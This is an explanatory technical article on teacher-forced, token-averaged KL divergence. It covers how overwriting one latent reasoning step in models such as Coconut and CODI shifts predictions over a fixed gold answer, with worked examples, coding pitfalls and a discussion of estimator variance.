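# Teacher-forced token-averaged KL divergence: measuring how an intervention changes a model's predictions over a fixed answer

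## What is being compared, and what does a reader need to know first?

Teacher-forced token-averaged KL divergence measures how much changing one internal state of a language model shifts the model's predictions over a fixed answer. It comes from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally. A researcher runs the model on a question twice, once unchanged and once with a single internal state overwritten. The researcher feeds both runs the same correct answer token by token, then averages the divergence between their predictions across tokens. The measure in this form is from *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, February 2026), a study of models that reason in vectors of numbers instead of written sentences.

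An intervention can change a model's predictions without changing its final answer. For example, in an arithmetic problem of the kind these models train on, a company has 600 employees, 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the model has to work out how many got neither. The dataset's answer is 360. Suppose a researcher overwrites one of the model's internal states partway through its reasoning, and the model still answers 360, but the probability it gives that answer falls from 95% to 55% (these percentages are invented). Comparing only the final answers would miss this change, so the researcher has to compare the predictions themselves.

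### From a hidden state to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. The model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. The final layer's output vector at each position is called the last hidden state.

To get a prediction, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

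$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits (raw scores) of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, which is a good reason to compare probabilities rather than logits. The full set of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

To generate text, the model picks a token from the distribution (either the most probable one or a random draw), appends it to the text so far, and predicts again. The probability of a whole string is the product of these next-token probabilities, including that of a special end-of-string symbol (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

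The loop makes two runs hard to compare. If one run starts its answer with "The" and the other starts with "360", their inputs differ from the second prediction on. Their second predictions will then differ partly because of the intervention and partly because of the different inputs.

### Overwriting one state

The baseline run is the undisturbed computation. For the intervened run, the researcher uses the same question and weights, keeps every reasoning step before step $t$, replaces the state at step $t$, and lets the model recompute everything after it. Li and colleagues write this in the notation of causal inference as $\mathrm{do}(h_t \leftarrow \tilde{h}_t)$, where $h_t$ is the state the model produced and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the replacement. They usually use a vector of zeros as the replacement.

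Recomputing the later steps matters because a state at step 2 can affect the answer either directly or through its effects on steps 3 and 4. If the researcher pasted in the new state and kept the old steps 3 and 4, only the direct effect would show up. Li and colleagues use deterministic runs where they can and fix the random seeds where they can't, so that the overwritten state is the only difference at the start.

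Researchers often read a hidden state without changing it by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the state as input and guesses some fact from it. In the example above, a probe might recover the number 180 (the employees with promotions) from a hidden state. That would show that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it, because a network can carry information that plays no part in its output. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the state and observing the output.

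### Holding the text fixed

Teacher forcing keeps two runs from drifting into different texts. The researcher feeds the model the tokens of a text chosen in advance, instead of the model's own output, and records the next-token distribution at each position.

Teacher forcing began as a way to train networks. Williams and Zipser (1989) named it in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, but described it as already common. Recurrent networks feed their own earlier outputs back in as inputs. Early in training those outputs are mostly wrong, and each error would spoil the inputs for every later step, so the trainer substitutes the correct value (the "teacher signal") wherever one exists. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues point out that this creates a mismatch, because the network sees observed values in training but has to run on its own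 predictions when it generates. Today's language models learn to predict the next token in much the same way.

This measure keeps the model's weights frozen and uses teacher forcing only to set the text the model reads. That text is the gold answer (the correct answer string from the dataset) placed in an answer template of fixed words such as "The answer is".

In the employee problem, after the reasoning steps, the researcher records the model's prediction for the first token of the answer text. The researcher then feeds in "The", regardless of what the model would have written, and records the next prediction. The researcher does the same with "answer" and "is", and the last of these predictions is for the position where 360 belongs. Both runs follow this procedure, so they have read identical words by the time they reach the number, and any difference between their distributions comes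 from the overwritten state. The result is two equally long lists of next-token distributions, aligned by position.

### How far apart are two distributions?

Each position now has a pair of distributions, and the researcher needs one number for the gap between them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, supplies it. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and interpretability researchers already use it to measure how much a prompt changes a model's output distribution. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

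$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is the sum, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the probability under $P$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The invented percentages from the start will do as an example. Lump together every token except 360, and each prediction becomes a biased coin: the baseline coin lands on "360" with probability 0.95 and on "something else" with 0.05, while the intervened coin has 0.55 and 0.45. Then

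$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.55} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.52 - 0.11 = 0.41 \text{ nats}.$$

If someone repeatedly tosses the baseline coin and an observer tries to work out which of the two coins it is, a divergence of 0.41 means that each toss multiplies the odds in favor of the baseline coin by $e^{0.41}$, about 1.5, on (geometric) average. If the two coins were identical, the divergence would be zero and the observer could not tell them apart however many tosses they saw.

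The second term in the sum is negative. Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The divergence has no upper limit, and it would be infinite if $Q$ gave zero probability to an outcome that had nonzero probability under $P$. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, apart from rounding errors, so the divergence between two language models can be very large but remains finite.

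KL divergence is also asymmetric, so careful writers avoid calling it a distance. Putting the intervened coin first gives 0.69 nats instead of 0.41 for the same pair. Li and colleagues put the baseline first. This weights the sum by the baseline's probabilities, so a shift counts most on tokens that were likely before the intervention.

The KL divergence between two whole language models is a sum over infinitely many possible strings, and Amini and colleagues explain that it generally can't be calculated exactly. The KL divergence between two next-token distributions has only one term per vocabulary item, so a computer can add up all the terms.

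### Reasoning steps without words

Nothing so far depends on what kind of state the researcher overwrites. Li and colleagues had a particular kind in mind.

Most reasoning models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, which is called chain of thought. On the employee problem, the written steps might be 600\*30/100=180, then 600\*10/100=60, then 600-240=360. Some newer models instead carry out each step as a hidden vector, called a latent step.

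One such method is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It gives the model two modes. In language mode, the model works as described above. In latent mode, it uses its last hidden state directly as the next input embedding, without converting it into a token. It repeats this for a set number of steps before a special marker switches it back to language mode. The hidden state need not correspond to any word. Researchers can still apply softmax to it to see which tokens it lies near, but the model doesn't use that output.

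Training a model to do this requires a curriculum. The model first learns from complete written solutions. In the next stage, one or more latent steps replace the first written step. Later stages replace the first two written steps, then the first three, until no written reasoning remains. At each stage, the training signal comes only from the remaining text, so it rewards a latent step for helping to predict what follows, not for encoding the sentence it replaced. The first latent step in the employee problem therefore does not necessarily represent the calculation of 180.

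*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model to reason in latent steps, but by a different method. It uses a single model as both teacher and student, with shared weights. As teacher, the model learns to write out its reasoning and then answer. As student, it produces latent steps before answering, again by feeding its last hidden state back in, but here after a small extra network has transformed it. An additional training term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's, so that the student reaches the answer in roughly the same internal state as if it had written the reasoning out.

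The matching happens only at the token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:", across all the model's layers. Li and colleagues describe it more loosely, as alignment at specific reasoning steps that encourages the latent steps to inherit a stepwise structure. In Shen and colleagues' own, narrower account, their method ties the end of the latent chain to the end of the written one and leaves the model to organise the steps in between. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) notes that in both methods the written reasoning supervises the latent steps only indirectly. In both methods, the developers also choose the number of latent steps before training. Li and colleagues' models have six.

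Researchers already had ways to test which steps matter in written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning off partway, had a model insert a mistake into one sentence, reworded the opening, or replaced all of it with rows of dots, and then checked the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested individual sentences. In one test, they generated 100 continuations with a given sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept the cases where the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning, and they compared the final answers with those from the first set. In another test, they blocked later tokens from attending to a sentence and averaged the resulting KL divergence over the tokens of each later sentence, which is close to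 the measure described here.

Li and colleagues say that step editing and ablation (removing a part to see the effect) cannot be directly applied to latent steps. That seems too strong for ablation. They stop the latent chain early, which is like cutting a text short, and overwriting a vector with zeros is similar to overwriting a sentence with dots. Blocking attention to a latent step should also be possible.

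Editing the meaning of a written step has no counterpart for latent vectors. Anyone can change "30% of 600 is 180" to "30% of 600 is 160" and see whether the error carries through to the answer, but nobody knows which change to a vector of several hundred numbers would have the same effect. Rewording has the same problem, since it requires a second vector that means the same as the first. So does Bogdan and colleagues' filter for sentences that differ in meaning. Shen and colleagues can decode some of CODI's latent steps into recognisable tokens, but getting a rough gist from a vector is much easier than constructing a vector with a chosen meaning.

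Li and colleagues therefore overwrite the vector without trying to interpret it, and look for the effect in the answer, the only place where the model still uses words. They do this for each latent step in turn and at several later stopping points, which produces a table of divergences called the influence matrix.

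## How is the number computed for one intervention on one question?

Each cell of the influence matrix is an average over many questions, and the value for each question comes from one pair of runs. The researcher picks an intervention step $t$ and a later readout step $s$, where the reasoning stops and the answer text begins. For example, with $t=3$ and $s=6$ in a six-step model, the researcher overwrites the third latent step, lets the model continue to the sixth, and then scores the answer.

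### From two runs to one number

The researcher stores the baseline run's latent steps $h_1$ to $h_s$, then overwrites $h_t$ and has the model recompute steps $t+1$ to $s$. The later states change, as the equations in Li and colleagues' paper make clear. Li and colleagues describe this as "keeping downstream computation unchanged" because the rule for getting from one step to the next stays the same.

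Overwriting $h_t$ only changes the model's next input, which is the main way that step affects later ones. It doesn't erase the intermediate results that the lower layers computed at the position that produced $h_t$. Later positions can still use those results through attention, which lets a position draw on information from earlier ones.

The researcher then appends the same answer text to both runs. Because the text is known in advance, the model can compute the next-token distributions for all positions in parallel. The prediction for each token comes from the position just before it, so the prediction for the first answer token comes from the last position before the answer. Code that is off by one position will compare predictions for the wrong tokens without raising an error.

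Write $x$ for the question, $a_1, \dots, a_L$ for the $L$ tokens of the answer text, and $a_{<\ell}$ for the tokens before position $\ell$. The token-averaged KL is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x)\;\Big\|\;p^{(s)}_{\text{int}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x)\right),$$

where $p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}$ and $p^{(s)}_{\text{int}}$ are the next-token distributions of the baseline and intervened runs when the reasoning stops after step $s$. Li and colleagues give the formula twice, with slightly different symbols. Their appendix uses $W_{t,s}$ for the value on one question and also for the average over questions, so it helps to check which one a given sentence is about.

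In pseudocode:

```
h = baseline_states(x, steps = 1..s)

g = copy of h
g[t] = replacement                  # for example, all zeros
for k = t+1 to s:
    g[k] = next_state(x, g[1..k-1])

P = softmax(answer_logits(x, h, a))   # L rows, one column per vocabulary item
Q = softmax(answer_logits(x, g, a))

total = 0
for l = 1 to L:
    total += sum over v of P[l,v] * (ln P[l,v] - ln Q[l,v])
return total / L
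```

An easy check on the code is to replace $h_t$ with itself. The result should be zero, apart from rounding.

The inner sum has to cover the whole vocabulary. Some programs return only the most probable tokens, to save memory. If a token is on the baseline's list but not the intervened run's, its intervened probability counts as zero and the divergence is infinite. Storing every probability takes little memory for short answers. GPT-2, one of the three base models that Li and colleagues use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a four-token answer needs about 200,000 probabilities per run.

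The measurement also takes little computation. Hao and colleagues count $n+1$ forward passes (runs of the input through the model's layers) for a Coconut model with $n$ latent steps: one to produce each step and one for all the text that follows. The baseline therefore takes $s+1$ passes. The intervened run can reuse the baseline's stored intermediate results up to step $t-1$, so it needs only $s-t$ passes to recompute the later steps and one to score the answer. With $t=3$ and $s=6$, the baseline takes 7 passes and the intervened run takes 4. The latent steps have to run one after another because each takes the previous one as its input.

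### The 360 example

In the employee problem, the last step subtracts 240 from 600 to get 360. Suppose the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) keeps each number whole, and the model has processed the answer text up to just before 360 in both runs. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Baseline | Intervened | Contribution to the KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.593 |
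| 240 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.181 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 |

The contributions add up to 0.378 nats, allowing for rounding. The intervention has made 240 the most probable answer, as if the model had left out the final subtraction. The token 180 contributes nothing because its probability is the same in both runs. Grouping the remaining tokens together can lower the KL divergence but cannot raise it, so the value over the full vocabulary would be at least 0.378 nats.

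*LightReasoner* (2025) measures the KL divergence between a stronger and a weaker model at each step of written reasoning. The divergence averages 1.99 where the two models disagree about the most probable token and 0.166 where they agree. By this rough standard, 0.378 is low for a change of answer, but the baseline in the example gave 360 a probability of only 70% and already gave 240 a substantial one. If it had given 360 a probability of 99%, the same intervened distribution would have produced a divergence above 1 nat.

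### Which distribution goes first

With the intervened run first, the same probabilities give 0.417 nats instead of 0.378. The gap is small here, but the only positive contribution with the baseline first comes from 360 losing probability, while the largest contribution with the intervened run first comes from 240 gaining it.

The gap between the two directions grows when the lost probability moves to a token that was unlikely in the baseline. Suppose that 360 still falls from 0.70 to 0.30, but the lost 0.40 goes to a token that had a probability of only 0.001 in the baseline, and nothing else changes. The divergence is 0.59 nats with the baseline first and 2.15 nats with the intervened run first. Li and colleagues' formula puts the baseline first, so its result barely depends on how unlikely the new predictions were in the baseline. That seems reasonable for studying which steps the original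 answer depends on, but it would be a poor choice for detecting interventions that make the model produce nonsense.

With the baseline first, an intervention that pushes the probability of 360 down to one in a million produces a divergence of more than 9 nats at that position. In an average over questions, that one question would count as much as two dozen like the example. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team of how reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions, avoids this problem by using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two. It gives the same value in either order and can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats. The team also chose it because it stays finite when a program has dropped the less probable tokens. For the 360 example it is 0.095 nats, which isn't comparable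 with the 0.378 from KL.

The order is also easy to get wrong in code. The KL function in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, takes its arguments in the opposite order from the usual mathematical notation. To get the divergence from baseline to intervened, the programmer has to pass the intervened log-probabilities first and the baseline distribution second. Someone who follows the order in the formula will get 0.417 instead of 0.378, with no obvious sign of the mistake.

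The library's default averaging also gives the wrong number. It divides the sum by the number of entries in the whole table, which is the number of positions times the vocabulary size. With two positions and GPT-2's vocabulary, a sum of 0.378 becomes about 0.000004. According to the library's documentation, this setting doesn't return the true KL divergence. The documentation offers another setting, "batchmean", which divides by the size of the table's first dimension. That gives the token average if the first dimension is the answer position. If the first dimension is the question, which is common, "batchmean" returns the sum over positions for a single question.

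### Dividing by the length of the answer

So far, the example covers only the position of the number, but the answer text also contains template words. Li and colleagues use a different template for each kind of model. The text is "### 360" for Coconut and "The answer is 360" for CODI. They chose the templates to match the format each kind of model saw in training, which makes sense because an unfamiliar format would add its own disturbance.

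If the intervention doesn't change the predictions for the template words, the sum over positions is 0.378 nats for every template, but the mean depends on how many tokens it is taken over.

| Scored text | Tokens | Sum (nats) | Mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| ### 360 | 2 | 0.378 | 0.189 |
| The answer is 360 | 4 | 0.378 | 0.094 |

The same change in a model's prediction of the answer gives a score twice as high for a Coconut model as for a CODI model. A reader who compared the raw scores might conclude that Coconut's latent steps matter twice as much.

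This problem arises only if the average includes the template tokens, and Li and colleagues' paper is unclear on whether it does. The formula in the main text divides by the length of $y^*$, which elsewhere in the paper means the correct answer alone. The appendix introduces the two templates and then defines $a_1, \dots, a_L$ as the "resulting gold answer token sequence", which suggests that the template words count. The appendix is more detailed, so it is probably right, but this is too uncertain to justify comparing raw values between Coconut and CODI. Comparing two latent steps within one model is much safer, because the template is the same for both.

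Leaving out the template words wouldn't make the values fully comparable, because models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Li and colleagues run their tests on GPT-2, a Llama 3 model and a Qwen3 model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) point out in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that Qwen3's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token. The number 360 therefore takes up three positions. In the example, almost all of the divergence would fall on the first digit, because 360, 240 and 180 begin differently and the remaining digits are nearly certain after the "3". The sum would still be 0.378, but the mean would drop to 0.126 for the number alone, 0.094 with "###" in front and 0.063 with "The answer is".

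Even the sum can change with the tokenizer. If the wrong answer were 340 instead of 240, with all probabilities unchanged, a tokenizer that keeps numbers whole would still give 0.378 nats. With separate digits, the two leading answers would share a first digit, so the divergence there would be only 0.017 nats. Among answers that start with 3, the baseline run gives a second digit of 6 a probability of 82% and 4 a probability of 18%, while the intervened run gives them 37.5% and 62.5%. The second digit therefore adds 0.425 nats, for a total of 0.442. The sum is higher because the researcher feeds both runs the "3" and counts the divergence at the second digit at full weight, although the baseline run would have written a "3" only 85% of the time.

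Summing also has the drawback that small shifts add up over more positions in long answers. Dividing by $L$ corrects for this. It works well if the shifts are spread fairly evenly over the answer, but badly if nearly all the change is at one token, as in the 360 example.

### Which tokens carry the change

Other studies that compare two sets of predictions over the same text find that the divergence is very uneven. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, scored a model's own written reasoning twice, once given only the question and once given extra information such as the correct solution. The mean KL divergence across 1,642 frequent tokens was 0.076. It was as high as 0.516 for "Hmm", or 6.8 times the mean, and 0.146 for the most frequent form of "Wait". The model had much less reason to hesitate when it was given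 the solution. The overall mean doesn't show that the disagreement was strongest at expressions of doubt.

*Sparse but Critical* compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, on text that the trained version wrote. The divergence is near zero at over 83% of positions with one training method and over 98% with another. In *LightReasoner*, 60% of tokens have a KL divergence below 0.1 and 20% exceed 0.4. The divergence spikes at steps such as arithmetic.

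These results make it plausible that a single token dominates the average over a short answer, but they differ on which kind of token it will be. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) compares one model's predictions over the same text with and without additional visual context. The divergence concentrates on quantities, labels and names of objects and stays near zero on function words such as "the", which matches the assumption in the 360 example. *Sparse but Critical* reports nearly the reverse, with numerals and operators dominating the low-divergence positions and common function words appearing among the high-divergence ones. One likely reason is that most numerals in a long written solution follow from the preceding text, while a word like "so" or "but" can determine the next step of the argument. In a short answer after latent reasoning, the number is the part that had to come from the reasoning. *Visual-OPSD*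 is also closer to Li and colleagues' setup, since both of its runs use the same weights.

Template words can still move, though. A model trained to follow its latent steps with "The answer is" will normally be almost certain of "The". Feeding it a vector of zeros might disturb that expectation without affecting the arithmetic. Suppose that one intervention shifts the prediction for "The" by 0.50 nats and leaves the other three positions alone, while another leaves the template alone and shifts the number by 0.378:

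| Intervention | The | answer | is | 360 | Mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disturbs the format | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| disturbs the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.094 |

The intervention that only disturbed the format looks more important by the mean. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence is highest near the start of the response, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Li and colleagues' heatmaps show only the averaged values, so a reader can't tell how much of any cell's value comes from the format.

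A profile by position, like the rows of this table, would settle the matter without extra computation, because the program must calculate every value before averaging them. In a study with many questions, the researcher can average the profile over questions while keeping the template positions separate from the answer. *Sparse but Critical* similarly plots the mean and median divergence against relative position for long texts, with bands showing the spread.

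Replacing the mean with another summary helps less when answers are this short. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) takes the median over positions when it compares predictions for the same message in different conversational roles. On a long message, the median keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating. On "The answer is 360", it would be zero, because the predictions at three of the four positions didn't change. In their attention-blocking test, Bogdan and colleagues average the logarithm of each token's KL divergence, which gives small values a lot of weight. If the KL divergence were a millionth of a nat at each of the three template words and 0.378 nats at the number, converting the average logarithm back into nats would give about 0.000025.

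Atkinson and colleagues leave out the fixed text. In their study, a model reports its preferences as a list of named attributes with numerical weights, and they average the KL divergence only over the positions that predict the numbers. They also include the position just after the last digit, because the prediction there shows whether the model would stop at 10 or go on to 100. Li and colleagues' formula ends with the prediction of the answer's last token. Unless their answer text includes an end marker, the formula would not measure a shift from 360 towards 3600 in a model that processes numbers digit by digit.

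## Why does scoring a fixed answer remove sampling noise, and what does it cost?

An obvious way to detect the effect of an intervention is to generate many answers from each run and compare how often the correct one appears. Small shifts get lost this way. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of 360 in the employee problem from 0.70 to 0.65 (invented figures). A researcher samples 100 answers from each run, the number of continuations that Bogdan and colleagues used when they resampled written reasoning. The difference between the two observed shares then has a standard error of

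$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} \approx 0.066,$$

which is larger than the shift. About one time in five, the intervened run would give more correct answers than the baseline run, and the intervention would appear to have helped. Getting the standard error down to half the shift would take 700 answers per run.

The researcher can skip this sampling because the model calculates the probabilities before it draws a token. Reading off 0.70 and 0.65 gives a difference of 0.05 with no sampling error, and it takes one forward pass per run after the latent steps. This avoids a lot of computation over an influence matrix. A six-step model has 15 pairs of an intervention step and a later readout step, and Li and colleagues evaluate their models on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. Sampling 100 answers for every pair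 and every question would require generating about two million answers from the intervened runs alone.

### What averaging over questions can fix

The single-question example overstates the problem somewhat, because each cell of the matrix is an average over questions, and averaging also reduces noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of noise in a test score. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from a large imaginary pool. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the average score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the sampling of answers. For the difference between two runs, with $n$ questions and $K$ sampled answers per run on each question, the split is

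$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(d_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i)\right]}{K}\right),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the baseline and intervened probabilities of the correct answer on question $i$, and $d_i = p_i - q_i$. The first term measures how much the true effect varies from question to question. The second comes only from sampling. It shrinks as $K$ grows, and it disappears when the researcher reads the probabilities directly.

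Suppose the baseline probability is 0.70 on all 1,319 questions, while the intervened probability averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10 between questions.

| Answers sampled per run and question | Standard error of the average shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0063 |
| 100 | 0.0033 |
| none (probabilities read directly) | 0.0028 |

Even one sampled answer per run would be enough to detect an average shift of 0.05, and sampling more than 100 adds little. Sampling is therefore a workable but wasteful way to estimate an average probability.

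Sampling answers works much worse for estimating a divergence. Sampling error makes the observed frequencies of two runs differ even when the runs are identical, and because KL divergence is never negative, these errors can't cancel out. For two identical runs with two possible answers, a KL divergence calculated from 100 sampled answers per run averages about 0.01 nats instead of zero. If the probability of one answer is 0.70 in the baseline run and 0.65 in the intervened run, the true divergence is 0.0056 nats, but the estimate would average about 0.015. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the average converges to the wrong value. The bias also grows with the number of possible answers, and a math problem has many. If an answer appears in the baseline sample but not in the intervened one, the estimate is infinite.

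With exact probabilities, the only remaining noise is the variation between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise, as opposed to the prediction noise that comes from sampling answers, and points out that nobody can reduce it while keeping the same questions. Data noise matters only when generalizing beyond the 1,319 questions, for which the average is exact. As an estimate for math problems in general, the average may be rough, since KL divergence has no upper limit and a few questions can dominate. Adding a standard error for each cell would take almost no extra computation, because the program has already calculated a value for every question.

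Anyone comparing two cells should also subtract them question by question before averaging. The same questions tend to produce high values in both cells, and subtraction removes this shared variation. If the values in the two cells vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but Miller's own formula gives a half.)

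### Randomness before the answer

Miller recommends reading next-token probabilities only for tests in which the model doesn't write out its reasoning. If it does, the probability of 360 depends on the reasoning it sampled, so reading that probability after a single sample leaves most of the randomness in place. Coconut and CODI don't have this problem because their latent steps involve no random draws. The measure therefore suits latent steps better than written ones, since recomputing written steps after an intervention normally means sampling new text.

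If a model's latent steps were random, using the same random draws in both runs would keep the randomness from being mistaken for an effect of the intervention. The result would still depend on the draws, so the researcher would have to average over several sets of them.

That average over matched draws can be far higher than the divergence between the two runs' overall answer distributions, though never lower. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and on half of the draws the baseline run gives 360 a probability of 0.9 and the intervened run gives it 0.1. On the other half, the two probabilities are swapped. The divergence is then 1.76 nats on every draw, but both runs answer 360 half of the time across all draws, so the divergence between their overall distributions is zero.

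The intervention can also introduce randomness. Besides replacing a state with zeros, Li and colleagues tried adding Gaussian noise to the original state or to an average state. Each draw of noise gives a different divergence, and the size of the effect depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring zeros.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so a shift from 0.70 to 0.65 would leave both runs answering 360 every time. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 between two possible answers would look like a complete reversal. Miller also gives an example with true/false questions where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero removes the sampling noise but rounds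 each probability to 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and more sampling can't reduce that variance.

### From next tokens to whole answers

Reading probabilities gives an exact number, but it is an exact measurement of only part of what a researcher might want to know. If the question is how much the intervention changed the model's answers, the natural quantity is the KL divergence between the two runs' distributions over whole answers. The chain rule for KL divergence connects it to next-token distributions:

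$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y\ldots)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the baseline and intervened distributions over whole answers, and $p$ and $q$ are the corresponding next-token distributions. The sum runs over every prefix $y$ of every possible answer, including the empty prefix, and $P(y\ldots)$ is the probability that the baseline run's answer begins with $y$. The rule holds because the probability of a string is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio of the string's probabilities under the two runs is a sum with one term per token. Averaging each term over the possible next tokens gives a next-token KL divergence.

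Suppose answers are two tokens long. Both runs start with A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, the two runs give the same next-token probabilities. After B, the baseline run gives the two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the intervened run gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The next-token divergence is zero at the start, zero after A, and $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.758$ nats after B. The baseline run starts with B 40% of the time, so the whole-answer divergence is $0.4 \times 1.758 \approx 0.703$ nats.

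Real answers have far too many prefixes to list, so researchers sample. The plain Monte Carlo method draws answers from the baseline run, calculates $\ln (P/Q)$ for each one, and takes the average. Amini and colleagues use the same sampled answers differently. At each position, they replace the log ratio for the token that the model happened to draw with the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization: replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is already known. For a single sampled answer in the example, the two methods give:

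| Sampled answer | Baseline probability | Plain Monte Carlo (nats) | Exact next-token KLs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then either token | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then the likely token | 0.36 | 2.197 | 1.758 |
| B, then the unlikely token | 0.04 | −2.197 | 1.758 |
| **Average** | | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| **Standard deviation** | | 1.20 | 0.86 |

Both methods are unbiased, meaning they give the right value on average. The second varies less here and never produces a negative estimate. It needs no extra runs of the model, since the model must calculate the full distribution at each position to draw a token.

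Amini and colleagues compared plain Monte Carlo estimates with estimates that use exact next-token divergences. They measured the KL divergence between two versions of GPT-2, one fine-tuned on film reviews and one trained further to write positive reviews. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations for each. Both methods put the average KL divergence at 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, using exact next-token divergences reduced the standard deviation of that average from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples. With ten samples per prompt, it fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

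They also compared a popular alternative that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds $Q/P - 1$ to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero and keeps every estimate from going negative, but it becomes very large when the model draws a string that is much more likely under $Q$ than under $P$. This estimator's standard deviation was 2.54. It would be a poor choice for studying interventions, because the intervened run may strongly favor an answer that the baseline run rarely gives.

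Amini and colleagues' method can have a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo, although they presented a proof that it never does. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample. The first model writes "ax" or "bx", each with probability 1/2. The second writes "ax" with probability 1/4, "bx" with probability 1/4 and "bz" with probability 1/2. Either string from the first model has a log ratio of exactly $\ln 2$, so plain Monte Carlo always gives the correct answer, 0.693 nats. The exact next-token divergences add up to 0.144 nats along "ax" and 1.242 nats along "bx". Their average is correct, but the estimate from any single sample is far off. In plain Monte Carlo, variation in the first token's log ratio is cancelled by variation in the second's, and averaging the two separately removes that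 cancellation.

Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues found that plain Monte Carlo had the lower variance in 1.5% of 4,096 combinations of prompt and model pair, although the share was 12.3% for one pair of models. They repeated the GPT-2 test with a model they trained themselves, and the standard deviation fell from 3.32 to 2.05. These figures are about 20 times the earlier ones, apparently because they describe a single prompt instead of an average over 512. Mixing the two estimates in the best proportion lowered the standard deviation to 1.90, and a mixture in that proportion can't have a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo.

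The variance fell most when the two models were similar. Using exact next-token divergences reduced it to between 6% and 11% of the plain Monte Carlo variance for successive versions of a fine-tuned Gemma model, but only to 86% for the GPT-2 pair with texts of up to 256 tokens. A baseline run and an intervened run share all their weights, so the method will probably work well for mild interventions, though overwriting a state with zeros may not be mild.

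### One path out of many

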